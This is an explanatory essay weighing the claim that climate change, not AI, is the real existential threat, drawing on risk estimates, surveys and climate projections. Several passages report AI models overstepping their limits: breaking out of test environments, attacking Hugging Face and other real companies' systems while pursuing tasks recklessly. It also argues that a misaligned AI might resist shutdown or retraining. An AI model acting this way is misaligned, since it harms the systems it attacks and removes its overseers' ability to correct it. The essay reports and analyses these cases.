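# The objection that climate change, not AI, is the real existential threat

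## What the objection says and who makes it

Many people respond to warnings about human extinction from artificial intelligence by saying that climate change is the real existential threat. In their view, scientists have measured climate change and people already suffer from it, while extinction by AI is a conjecture that distracts from it. The objection became common in May 2023, when several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and it returned in September 2026 after new warnings from inside the AI companies. Computer scientists, philosophers, technology critics and climate writers have all raised it, though they don't all mean the same thing.

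Geoffrey Hinton made a well-known early comparison from the other side in May 2023. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, told Reuters that he would not want to "devalue climate change" but that AI "might end up being more urgent". Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that Hinton thought the remedy for climate change was obvious, which was to stop burning carbon, but saw no clear remedy for AI.

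### Two meanings of "existential"

In everyday speech, an existential threat is a grave threat to life as we know it. It need not kill everyone, and people might eventually recover from it. Researchers who study the end of humanity use the word more narrowly. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, takes existential risk to include "human extinction and other ways that humanity's entire potential could be permanently lost". An existential catastrophe is an event that causes such a loss, either by extinction or by a permanent collapse or loss of control over humanity's future. A disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could rebuild is a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

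If warming killed hundreds of millions of people over a century and made whole regions unlivable, most people would call that existential. On the technical definition, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, so long as civilisation could recover. Both senses appear in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The guide notes that people often regard climate change as the most significant existential risk, but says the scientific consensus is that it will do extreme damage and is unlikely to end civilisation. That sounds like a dismissal to someone who uses "existential" in the everyday sense. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this complaint under *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, and added that most people find extinction and a ruined, post-apocalyptic world so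 awful that both warrant equal effort.

The same confusion can inflate the danger from AI. The climate writer Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, objected to a widely shared claim that experts see a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. She traced it to a 2025 survey of 272 AI experts, who had judged many categories of AI risk at least 10 percent likely to produce a "catastrophic outcome". In that survey, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. Prideaux granted that in an older study some experts did put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 percent, but over a century or with no timeframe specified.

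A good part of the dispute is about definitions, since two people can agree on every forecast about warming and still disagree about whether to call it existential. The sides also disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, whether climate change could permanently damage humanity's prospects, and where money and attention should go.

### Three claims that usually travel together

Prideaux argues forcefully that climate harm is documented while AI extinction is imagined. Researchers already attribute hundreds of billions in economic losses to climate change, and she cites a calculation of 96,893 deaths in a single year through one pathway alone. She resents a double standard in which climate scientists spent decades meeting ever higher standards of proof, while the public accepts experts' subjective guesses about AI almost at once. She argues that evidence should count for more than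 vividness, not that the AI risk is zero. Her argument is hard to fault as a case for acting on climate now, but it falls short as an argument about existential risk in the technical sense, because the harm she cites is terrible but recoverable. Both sides are forecasting when they predict the end of civilisation, since nobody has observed climate change cause one either.

The claim about distraction is separate and doesn't assume bad faith. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws each year, funders have fixed budgets, and public debate tends to settle on a few subjects at a time. If AI extinction takes up some of this capacity, less is left for other problems. This is a claim about how people and institutions behave, so it can be checked against evidence, which a later section covers.

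Critics have also argued from the start that the AI industry is itself a climate danger, because its data centres use enormous amounts of power, much of it from fossil fuels. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption" among the present harms that critics saw in 2023. The writer Stephanie Hare went further that year, according to Decision Marketing's *Big tech ‘covering up the threat AI poses to the climate’*, and accused large technology companies of talking up future risks to avoid discussing what she called the "now risks". The charge is attractive because it holds whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligent machine. It also gives these critics a reason to want AI slowed down, which puts them closer in practice to the people who fear extinction than either group tends to admit.

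### 2023: a warning that left climate out

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making it "a global priority" to reduce the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other "societal-scale risks" that deserve the same treatment. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention climate change, though the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) counted climate scientists among the supporters.

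Readers immediately noticed that the *Statement on AI Extinction* left out climate change. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on the statement, one commenter was surprised, because they thought climate was the one major risk the world was handling well and therefore a better model for AI. Others defended the omission, arguing that pandemics and nuclear war involve fewer actors and strike more abruptly, as AI might. They also expected a mention of climate to draw criticism from the American left for belittling climate change and from the right for treating it as real. The drafters may have had other reasons. The statement introduces its examples with "such as," which leaves room for climate, though a reader who cares about it could understandably miss that.

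The philosopher Seth Lazar and two colleagues replied on the day of release with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They wrote that catastrophic climate change "has very likely already begun" and asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. They then put a dilemma to the signatories. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee, more urgent problems should come first. By more urgent problems they mostly meant other harms from AI, such as inequality and the concentration of power, and they used climate change as a comparison. The dilemma was fair in 2023, when they could suppose that most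 signatories thought runaway AI "a way off yet". It is weaker now, because by 2026 some of the same signatories were saying that the danger was close and asking for a slowdown.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers, made a longer version of the case. One of the four was a vice president at Google. They argued that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own account. In their view, AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and could do without them only in a fully automated economy. Such an economy would take so long to build that humans would have many chances, which they called "checkpoints", to step in. They therefore judged extinction by a rogue AI possible but very unlikely.

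They likened the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation, however improbable, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, which they took as a sign that the method is broken. As a counterexample, they noted that a large asteroid strike could end humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing one and a great deal on clean energy, because a strike is improbable and climate change is pressing. They concluded that making AI extinction a global priority would probably distract people from "more pressing matters outside of AI, such as climate change".

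The asteroid comparison depends on how likely extinction by AI is. If it is about as likely as a civilisation-ending impact, Richards and colleagues are right about where the money should go. If the probability is anywhere near Ord's estimate, the wager comparison fails, because a sizeable risk justifies spending without any appeal to infinities. They were otherwise careful. They described climate change as "a real civilizational — perhaps even existential — risk", a hedged phrase that covers both senses of "existential", and they wanted some research on AI extinction to continue. They also rejected the charge against the industry, at least as of 2023, writing that AI's carbon emissions were minuscule even compared with those of computing as a whole.

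Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, sees AI as a way to address climate change. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers the week after the statement, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", though he promised to talk to people who thought otherwise. That letter did not discuss climate, but in *The World Needs More Intelligence* (2024) he proposed to "double down on AI" to solve big problems like climate change. He still doubted the danger in the meantime, and in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum he spoke of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". On this view, fear of AI harms the climate by holding back a tool for repairing it. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben disputed that in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, answering that engineers have already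 made solar power, wind power and batteries so cheap that the work does not need artificial intelligence.

How common is the objection outside these circles? The best evidence is a survey from later in 2023. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety), David Moss and colleagues at that research group showed the sentence to 1,101 American adults recruited online and asked them to explain their view. Of these, 342 disagreed with it, and the researchers sorted their explanations by theme:

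| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |

Respondents could give more than one reason. Moss reported that they named climate change "particularly commonly" among the causes absent from the statement, but he published no count, so the survey doesn't show what share of Americans raise it. At most, it was about 123 people (36 percent of 342), or 11 percent of everyone surveyed, and many of those wrote about war or pandemics, which the statement had just mentioned. Some did mean climate change, and meant extinction literally. One wrote, "The change in environment will make us extinct way way sooner than AI". Younger opponents pointed to other priorities more often than older ones (43.3 against 27.8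 percent). Moss thought this gap made sense in hindsight but wanted to see it confirmed in a larger sample. He also warned that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations, and that someone who rejects the comparison with nuclear war might still support action on AI.

### 2026: the September warnings and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, posted that his former employer and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to Bryant (2026) in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, Hubinger put the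 chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10 percent, which may well be the figure that Prideaux took for a garbled survey result. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

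The replies came within a week. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess whether the executives were sincere. She wrote that talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms either way, and that it came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. Two days later the news outlet Zeteo published an essay by the technology critic Paris Marx alongside one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the extinction threat is real. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and the suspicion of motive applies less to Coxon, who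 had just quit, than to a chief executive raising money.

By October the comparison had reached the general press, with The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) presenting AI as the threat that had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". The fullest statement of the objection followed in November, from six researchers. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, brought all the strands together in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

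1. Anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance of destroying humanity must expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. That expectation is baseless, so any rational estimate of the chance of doom "should be minuscule".
3. Meanwhile the race to build AGI raises AI's energy demand towards 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, and fossil fuels will probably meet most of the increase.
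4. Warming is already set to pass the 1.5 degree target of the Paris agreement and could reach 2.8 degrees by 2100. To keep even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe, the world must cut emissions by 18 percent before the decade ends.
5. An AGI that could solve the climate crisis is unlikely to arrive in time.
6. The race could therefore hasten catastrophic and irreversible climate change, which "itself poses an existential risk to humanity".

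Hattiangadi and colleagues concentrate on the second step, where they criticize a recent paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, who predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that rapid, self-reinforcing progress to superhuman AI will follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that Chan's group never specify rigorously how the research must advance for this to happen. Progress depends on model design, hardware, data and training environments, and a bottleneck in any of them could stop it. It might also require discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They say no one can give a precise roadmap to AGI because no one knows how to build it. In their view, the forecast relies on AI systems working out how to build it by themselves, and the ability to write and debug code is poor evidence that the systems can.

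They also deny that the summer's most alarming incident undermines their argument. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hattiangadi and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the system's designers did not intend. They argue that the blame belongs to OpenAI, which had trained the models to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks on a hacking test with too little supervision. They also argue that talk of models "going rogue" wrongly implies human-like intentions. They are persuasive about the blame, but intentions matter less than they suggest, because a system that pursues an unintended goal persistently and skilfully can do great damage with or without human-like intentions.

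Hattiangadi and colleagues reasonably doubt the 2028 forecast, but the conclusion they draw is much too strong. Bottlenecks are a reason to be unsure when AGI will come. They themselves call its imminence "highly uncertain", yet they treat the chance of doom as close to nil, although AGI that arrives in 2040 could be as dangerous as AGI that arrives in 2028. Not knowing how to build something smarter than ourselves also doesn't show that our machines can't get there, since programmers have written chess programs that beat every human player. If they demand a precise roadmap, a sceptic could equally ask for the steps that lead from 2.8 degrees of warming to the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because irreversible warming is not in itself such a loss. Their points about energy and emissions still hold, because they do not depend on whether AGI is near.

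## Why Ord and others rank AI above climate change

People who rank AI above climate change mostly accept the mainstream science on warming. They think AI is more likely to end humanity's prospects, could do so sooner, and would do damage that nobody could repair. Toby Ord estimated both risks in *The Precipice* (2020), and much of the dispute since has been about whether his estimate for AI deserves any trust.

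### Ord's estimates

For each danger, Ord gave his best guess at the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
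| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is highly capable AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. The estimates are for existential catastrophe in the technical sense, not for deaths, so a permanent loss of control to machines would count even if nobody died. Someone could accept the table and still expect climate change to kill more people this century than AI will, because on Ord's numbers AI will most likely cause no existential catastrophe.

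In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord explained his AI figure. He put the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 percent. If they do, he saw an 80 percent chance that we stay in charge of our future and a 20 percent chance that we don't, which makes the overall risk 10 percent. He argued that humans, rather than orangutans or blackbirds, decide what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to learn and work together, and that a more intelligent machine would take that position from us. This is a decent reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify choosing 20 percent over 2 or 60. Forecasters can at least check the 50 percent against the progress of AI, but they have no past cases on which to base the 20 percent.

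Ord warned readers that his estimates were orders of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a mostly admiring post, the Effective Altruism Forum user MichaelA found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Even if the risk from AI is a third of Ord's estimate and the risk from climate change is three times his estimate, the AI risk is still about eleven times as large. The two are equal only if his combined errors reach a factor of 100.

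MichaelA also pointed out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The 1 in 10 might refer only to AI systems that seize control, or it might also include people misusing AI that follows instructions and a gradual handover of power that nobody chose. If it refers only to seizures of control, the total risk from AI would be higher than the figure in the table.

Another objection is to giving each risk its own row. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises treating such risks as nearly independent, since they affect one another. For instance, climate change might do its worst damage by making war more likely. According to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thinks great-power war adds more than one percentage point of existential risk this century. If warming were responsible for a tenth of that, the risk attributed to climate change would roughly double, to about 1 in 500. That would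 matter a lot for climate policy, but AI would still rank far higher.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to issue new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He judged that climate risk had gone down and that the picture for AI was mixed. Competition between the largest technology companies had made AI more dangerous, while governments had started to take the problem seriously. The move to language models had good and bad effects. The book had concentrated on AI agents, systems that act in the world to reach a goal, and language models are not agents by nature. Their training on human writing also gives them a great deal of information about human values, so the remaining difficulty is "making them care". Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of language models anyway,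 and they have, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How far to trust 1 in 10

Other people have tried to estimate the danger from AI, though they have rarely asked exactly Ord's question. These are some of their median answers:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment (no date given) | 5% |
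| Specialists, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | The same | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioning 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and publishing the full paper two years later. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For the question in the table, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent, which is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. So Ord's figure is within the range of opinion in the field, and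 Hattiangadi and colleagues' "minuscule" is well below the middle of that range.

The survey is weaker support than it looks. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. A 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

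Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to people who had come to hear about AI risk at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The choice of respondents can also bias estimates downward. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

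In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and some superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. The organisers hoped that debate would move the two groups towards agreement on AI, but at the end the specialists still put the risk almost six times as high as the superforecasters did. Part of the gap may come from who took part, since 42 percent of the specialists had been to meetups of effective altruists, the movement in which much of the concern about AI grew up, against 9 percent of the superforecasters.

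The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later got 22 people from opposite ends of this dispute to work through it. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The sceptics' figure for AI is about the same as Ord's figure for climate change, 1 in 1,000. If they are right, his ranking holds only if the risk from climate change is well below his estimate, which the sceptics might also believe.

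Forecasting records have not settled this so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, and found that the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. The underestimates of AI are a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast it will improve. They are much weaker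 evidence about whether very capable AI would turn on us, and no tournament can score that question in time to be useful.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the newest panel, gives experts' answers from May and June 2026. The median expert thought a mass-casualty AI catastrophe would be five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Experts attributed about two-thirds of all mass-casualty risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only roughly 30 percent if it is slow, leaving most of the risk to war, disease, climate change and other causes. These forecasts can't directly confirm Ord's figure because they concern deaths, and humanity might recover from many of the disasters they cover. They suggest that confidence in his ranking should depend on how fast one expects AI to improve.

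### What 2026 has added

Most of this year's evidence points towards the rapid case. In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was now helping with the research. Days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. It said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

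Other incidents resembled the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models. These incidents fall far short of taking over the world, but they show that an AI system can, in practice, continue a task past the point where its makers would have wanted it to stop.

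In October 2026, METR agreed on balance with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. This is good support for the view that today's AI can't destroy humanity. But this kind of safety declines as the models improve, and they are improving faster than before.

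### Speed

Hinton's remark in 2023 that AI might prove "more urgent" than climate change concerned the threat's timing as much as its size. Warming builds over decades, and people can measure it and adjust along the way. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls it "surprisingly plausible", though far from guaranteed, that AGI will arrive within a decade, and explains why events might then move quickly. Companies can copy an AI worker as often as their hardware allows, perhaps millions of times. Once such workers do most AI research, they build better AI, which does the research faster still. Changes that once took centuries could take decades or less, leaving governments very little time to notice and fix mistakes.

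Many forecasters expect a slower schedule. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, which implies only about a 40 percent chance by then. However, the same experts also forecast a nearer measure, METR's estimate of how long a software task, in human working hours, a model can complete with 80 percent success. They expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

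If AGI comes late, the argument from speed loses most of its force, and the world faces several decades of worsening climate without either the dangers of AGI or its help. Governments busy with crop failures and migration might also be worse at cooperating on AI when they need to. Doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028 hardly affect Ord's estimate, though, because he assumed only an even chance of smarter-than-human AI over a whole century.

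Speed is also a poorer guide to priorities than it seems, because a slow danger can need prompt action. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay in cutting emissions adds to warming that people will feel decades from now.

Richards and colleagues expected humans to get many chances to step in before AI could do without them, and some warnings look likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. But warnings help only if people respond to them. Many people in biosecurity had expected Covid to prompt at least a brief burst of panicked spending on defences against the next pandemic, but according to Ord, Britain and the United States hardly managed even that. The response to decades of warnings about climate change has not been encouraging either.

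The question-and-answer site AISafety.info uses climate change to answer a related objection, that present harms should come before future ones. Its article *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because warming is already causing droughts. The article is about bias in AI systems, but the point also works against Prideaux, because documented harm today is no reason to ignore a larger harm later. The analogy doesn't show that the later harm from AI is real, and the physics of sea-level rise is far better established than anything in the case about AI.

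### Recovery

Most climate disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild. Warming has no goals and does not react when people build sea walls or move their farms. A highly capable AI with the wrong goal might resist attempts to switch it off or retrain it, because either would stop it from reaching that goal. *What are existential risks (x-risks)?*, another AISafety.info answer, describes the result as either extinction, possibly as a side effect, or a permanent dystopia, and says there is no working plan for controlling an AI vastly smarter than humans. 80,000 Hours adds that AI could more easily gather the resources to disempower people if they had already given it crucial jobs in the economy.

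The site's *A case for AI safety* says that advanced AI could help solve climate change if it goes well, but that it would be "game over for humanity" if these systems did not reliably pursue the goals we intend. On that view, AI has to come first because a mistake with AI would also end any chance of repairing the climate. The argument is sound if an AI that can resist correction is coming, but it assumes this and gives no independent reason to believe it. As far as anyone knows, the 2026 break-ins were all correctable.

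Ord's estimates already take recoverability into account. He counted only catastrophes that humanity could not recover from, which is a large part of why climate change scores so low in his table. Someone who cites his 1 in 1,000 for climate change against 1 in 10 for AI, and then adds that we could recover from climate change, has counted the same consideration twice.

The climate side also has a good reply. Hinton told Reuters, as Firstpost reported, that if people stop burning carbon, "eventually things will be OK". That could take a very long time, because some of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for thousands of years. Survivors of a collapse would have to rebuild in a much hotter climate than the one in which farming developed, with the easiest coal, oil and ores already dug up. Small societies have collapsed and been replaced, but nobody has seen a worldwide industrial civilisation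 fall and recover, so the claim that survivors would rebuild is also a forecast.

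## Whether climate change could end civilisation for good

Ord divides the danger from climate change into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. The answers to the first two have become more reassuring since he wrote *The Precipice*. Most of the disagreement about whether climate change could end civilisation is about the third question, which is much harder to answer.

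### How hot it could get

Climate scientists write scenarios for future emissions, called emissions pathways, and work out how the climate would respond to each, rather than trying to predict emissions directly. For years the worst of the standard pathways was RCP8.5, in which the world keeps burning more and more fossil fuel. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that many of the direst predictions came from RCP8.5 and that the world was clearly not following it. Emissions were heading between the two lowest of the four standard pathways. That disappointed people who had hoped for faster cuts, but Ord thought the existential risk had fallen, because most of it lies in the extreme cases.

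The second question depends on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. The doubling alone would add about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds respond in ways that are hard to model. For forty years scientists could say only that sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a one in six chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C. Ord saw much of the existential risk in that higher range.

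In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4°C and gave a 95 percent chance that it is below 5°C. The IPCC combined evidence from the physics of feedbacks, temperature records and ancient climates, which are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The lower top of the range reduces the estimated risk of extinction, but mild outcomes also became less likely because the bottom of the range rose.

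Since Ord's talk, modellers have also lowered their worst case. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) uses a simple climate model to run the scenarios intended for the next IPCC assessment. The highest reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.6 to 4.4°C, while its predecessor reached 4.7°C in the same model. The new scenario assumes that governments roll back their climate policies, but that cheap solar, wind and batteries still prevent the coal boom assumed in the old one. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and today's course to real progress, and the rest to the old worst case never having been very likely.

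Projections of warming under current policies have stopped improving. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection for 2100 from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, partly because of changes in method. This October's figure was again 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C, up from 2.6°C, and describes climate action as stalled for five years.

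UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even the lowest warming path still possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and requires an 18 percent cut in emissions by 2030. Hattiangadi and colleagues said the same 18 percent cut was needed for even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. In UNEP's report, the cut is needed to return to 1.5°C with as little overshoot as possible, which is a far more demanding goal than keeping civilisation going.

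Extreme warming has become less likely but is still possible. Hausfather finds that if policies stay at their 2025 level, the chance of reaching 4°C is about 3 percent by 2100 but 25 percent by 2150. In the high scenario, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is around 60 percent, and the chance of passing 5°C is roughly 20 percent. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, and their designers accept that the future could fall outside their range. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, adds that temperatures have lately risen faster than expected, so warming well above the central estimates is "certainly not out of the question". Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate covers only a hundred years, and much of the remaining danger of extreme heat comes later than that.

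### Could warming kill everyone directly?

To end civilisation for good, climate change would have to leave nowhere on Earth where people could live and grow food. Venus shows that a planet can get that hot. It may once have had an ocean, but it is closer to the Sun, and as the water evaporated, the vapour trapped more heat until the surface was hot enough to melt lead. In *The Precipice*, Ord named this runaway greenhouse effect and a milder version of it as the only known ways climate change could directly cause extinction or irrevocable collapse. *Climate change*, a problem profile by the charity 80,000 Hours, cites research suggesting that our carbon dioxide probably couldn't set off the runaway effect even in principle. Losing the oceans would also take hundreds of millions of years.

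Clouds are a more immediate worry. One study found that if carbon dioxide reached about three times today's concentration, the clouds that shade large parts of the oceans could break up, adding 8°C to the 6 or 7°C of warming already expected at that level. Many scientists, though not all, think the study's model is too simple. 80,000 Hours therefore takes about 13°C as the upper limit on warming that happens too fast for people to adapt. Warming that much would require burning far more fuel than anyone now expects. By the highest estimate, recoverable fossil fuels contain nearly three times as much carbon as would be emitted by 2100 in the new high scenario.

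If the world warmed by 13°C, people in the tropics couldn't work outdoors for most of the year, and people in today's temperate regions couldn't for about half of it. Warming of more than 10°C would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate. One expert's best guess, given to 80,000 Hours, was that drought and failed harvests at 13°C would kill hundreds of millions of people. But a large part of the land would stay cool enough to live on and farm, and the warming would take decades, giving people time to move and build.

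Sea levels rise even more slowly. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres, flooding fifty major cities but leaving most land dry. Cities can adapt to higher water, as Tokyo did when it sank by about four metres during the twentieth century.

80,000 Hours concludes that the chance of warming severe enough to cause extinction directly is below 1 in 1,000,000. John Halstead, a researcher who wrote the book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. Both are convincing about extinction, because the physical limits are fairly well understood and people already live in a huge range of climates. The evidence on permanent collapse is weaker. 80,000 Hours says that civilisation would survive 13°C of warming, but nearly all its evidence is about whether people would survive.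 If South Asia could no longer feed itself, the outcome would depend at least as much on how governments and armies responded as on the climate.

### What nobody has studied

The best-known case for taking collapse seriously is *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues. It argues that scientists have badly neglected the worst outcomes, especially those from warming of 3°C or more, and that the greatest danger may come from failed harvests, financial crises and conflicts making one another worse, rather than from any single disaster. It calls for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

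This weakens one of 80,000 Hours' main arguments, that "nothing in the IPCC's report suggests that civilisation will be destroyed". The IPCC reviews existing research, so if hardly anyone has studied how warming might bring down a civilisation, it will have little to say about that danger, however large it is. Scientists also have professional reasons to be cautious, since an alarming forecast that turns out to be wrong hurts them more than a mild one.

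80,000 Hours replies that the IPCC has tried to allow for unknown unknowns, and that errors in several independent lines of evidence should mostly cancel out. This is a good answer about climate sensitivity, which the IPCC was assessing when it made this argument, but it doesn't address how states behave when food runs short. Ord was more cautious, writing that it "wouldn't be astonishing" if changes of unprecedented size or speed led directly to our permanent ruin by some unknown mechanism. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a thousand times as high as 80,000 Hours' figure for direct extinction, and this allowance for ignorance probably explains much of the difference.

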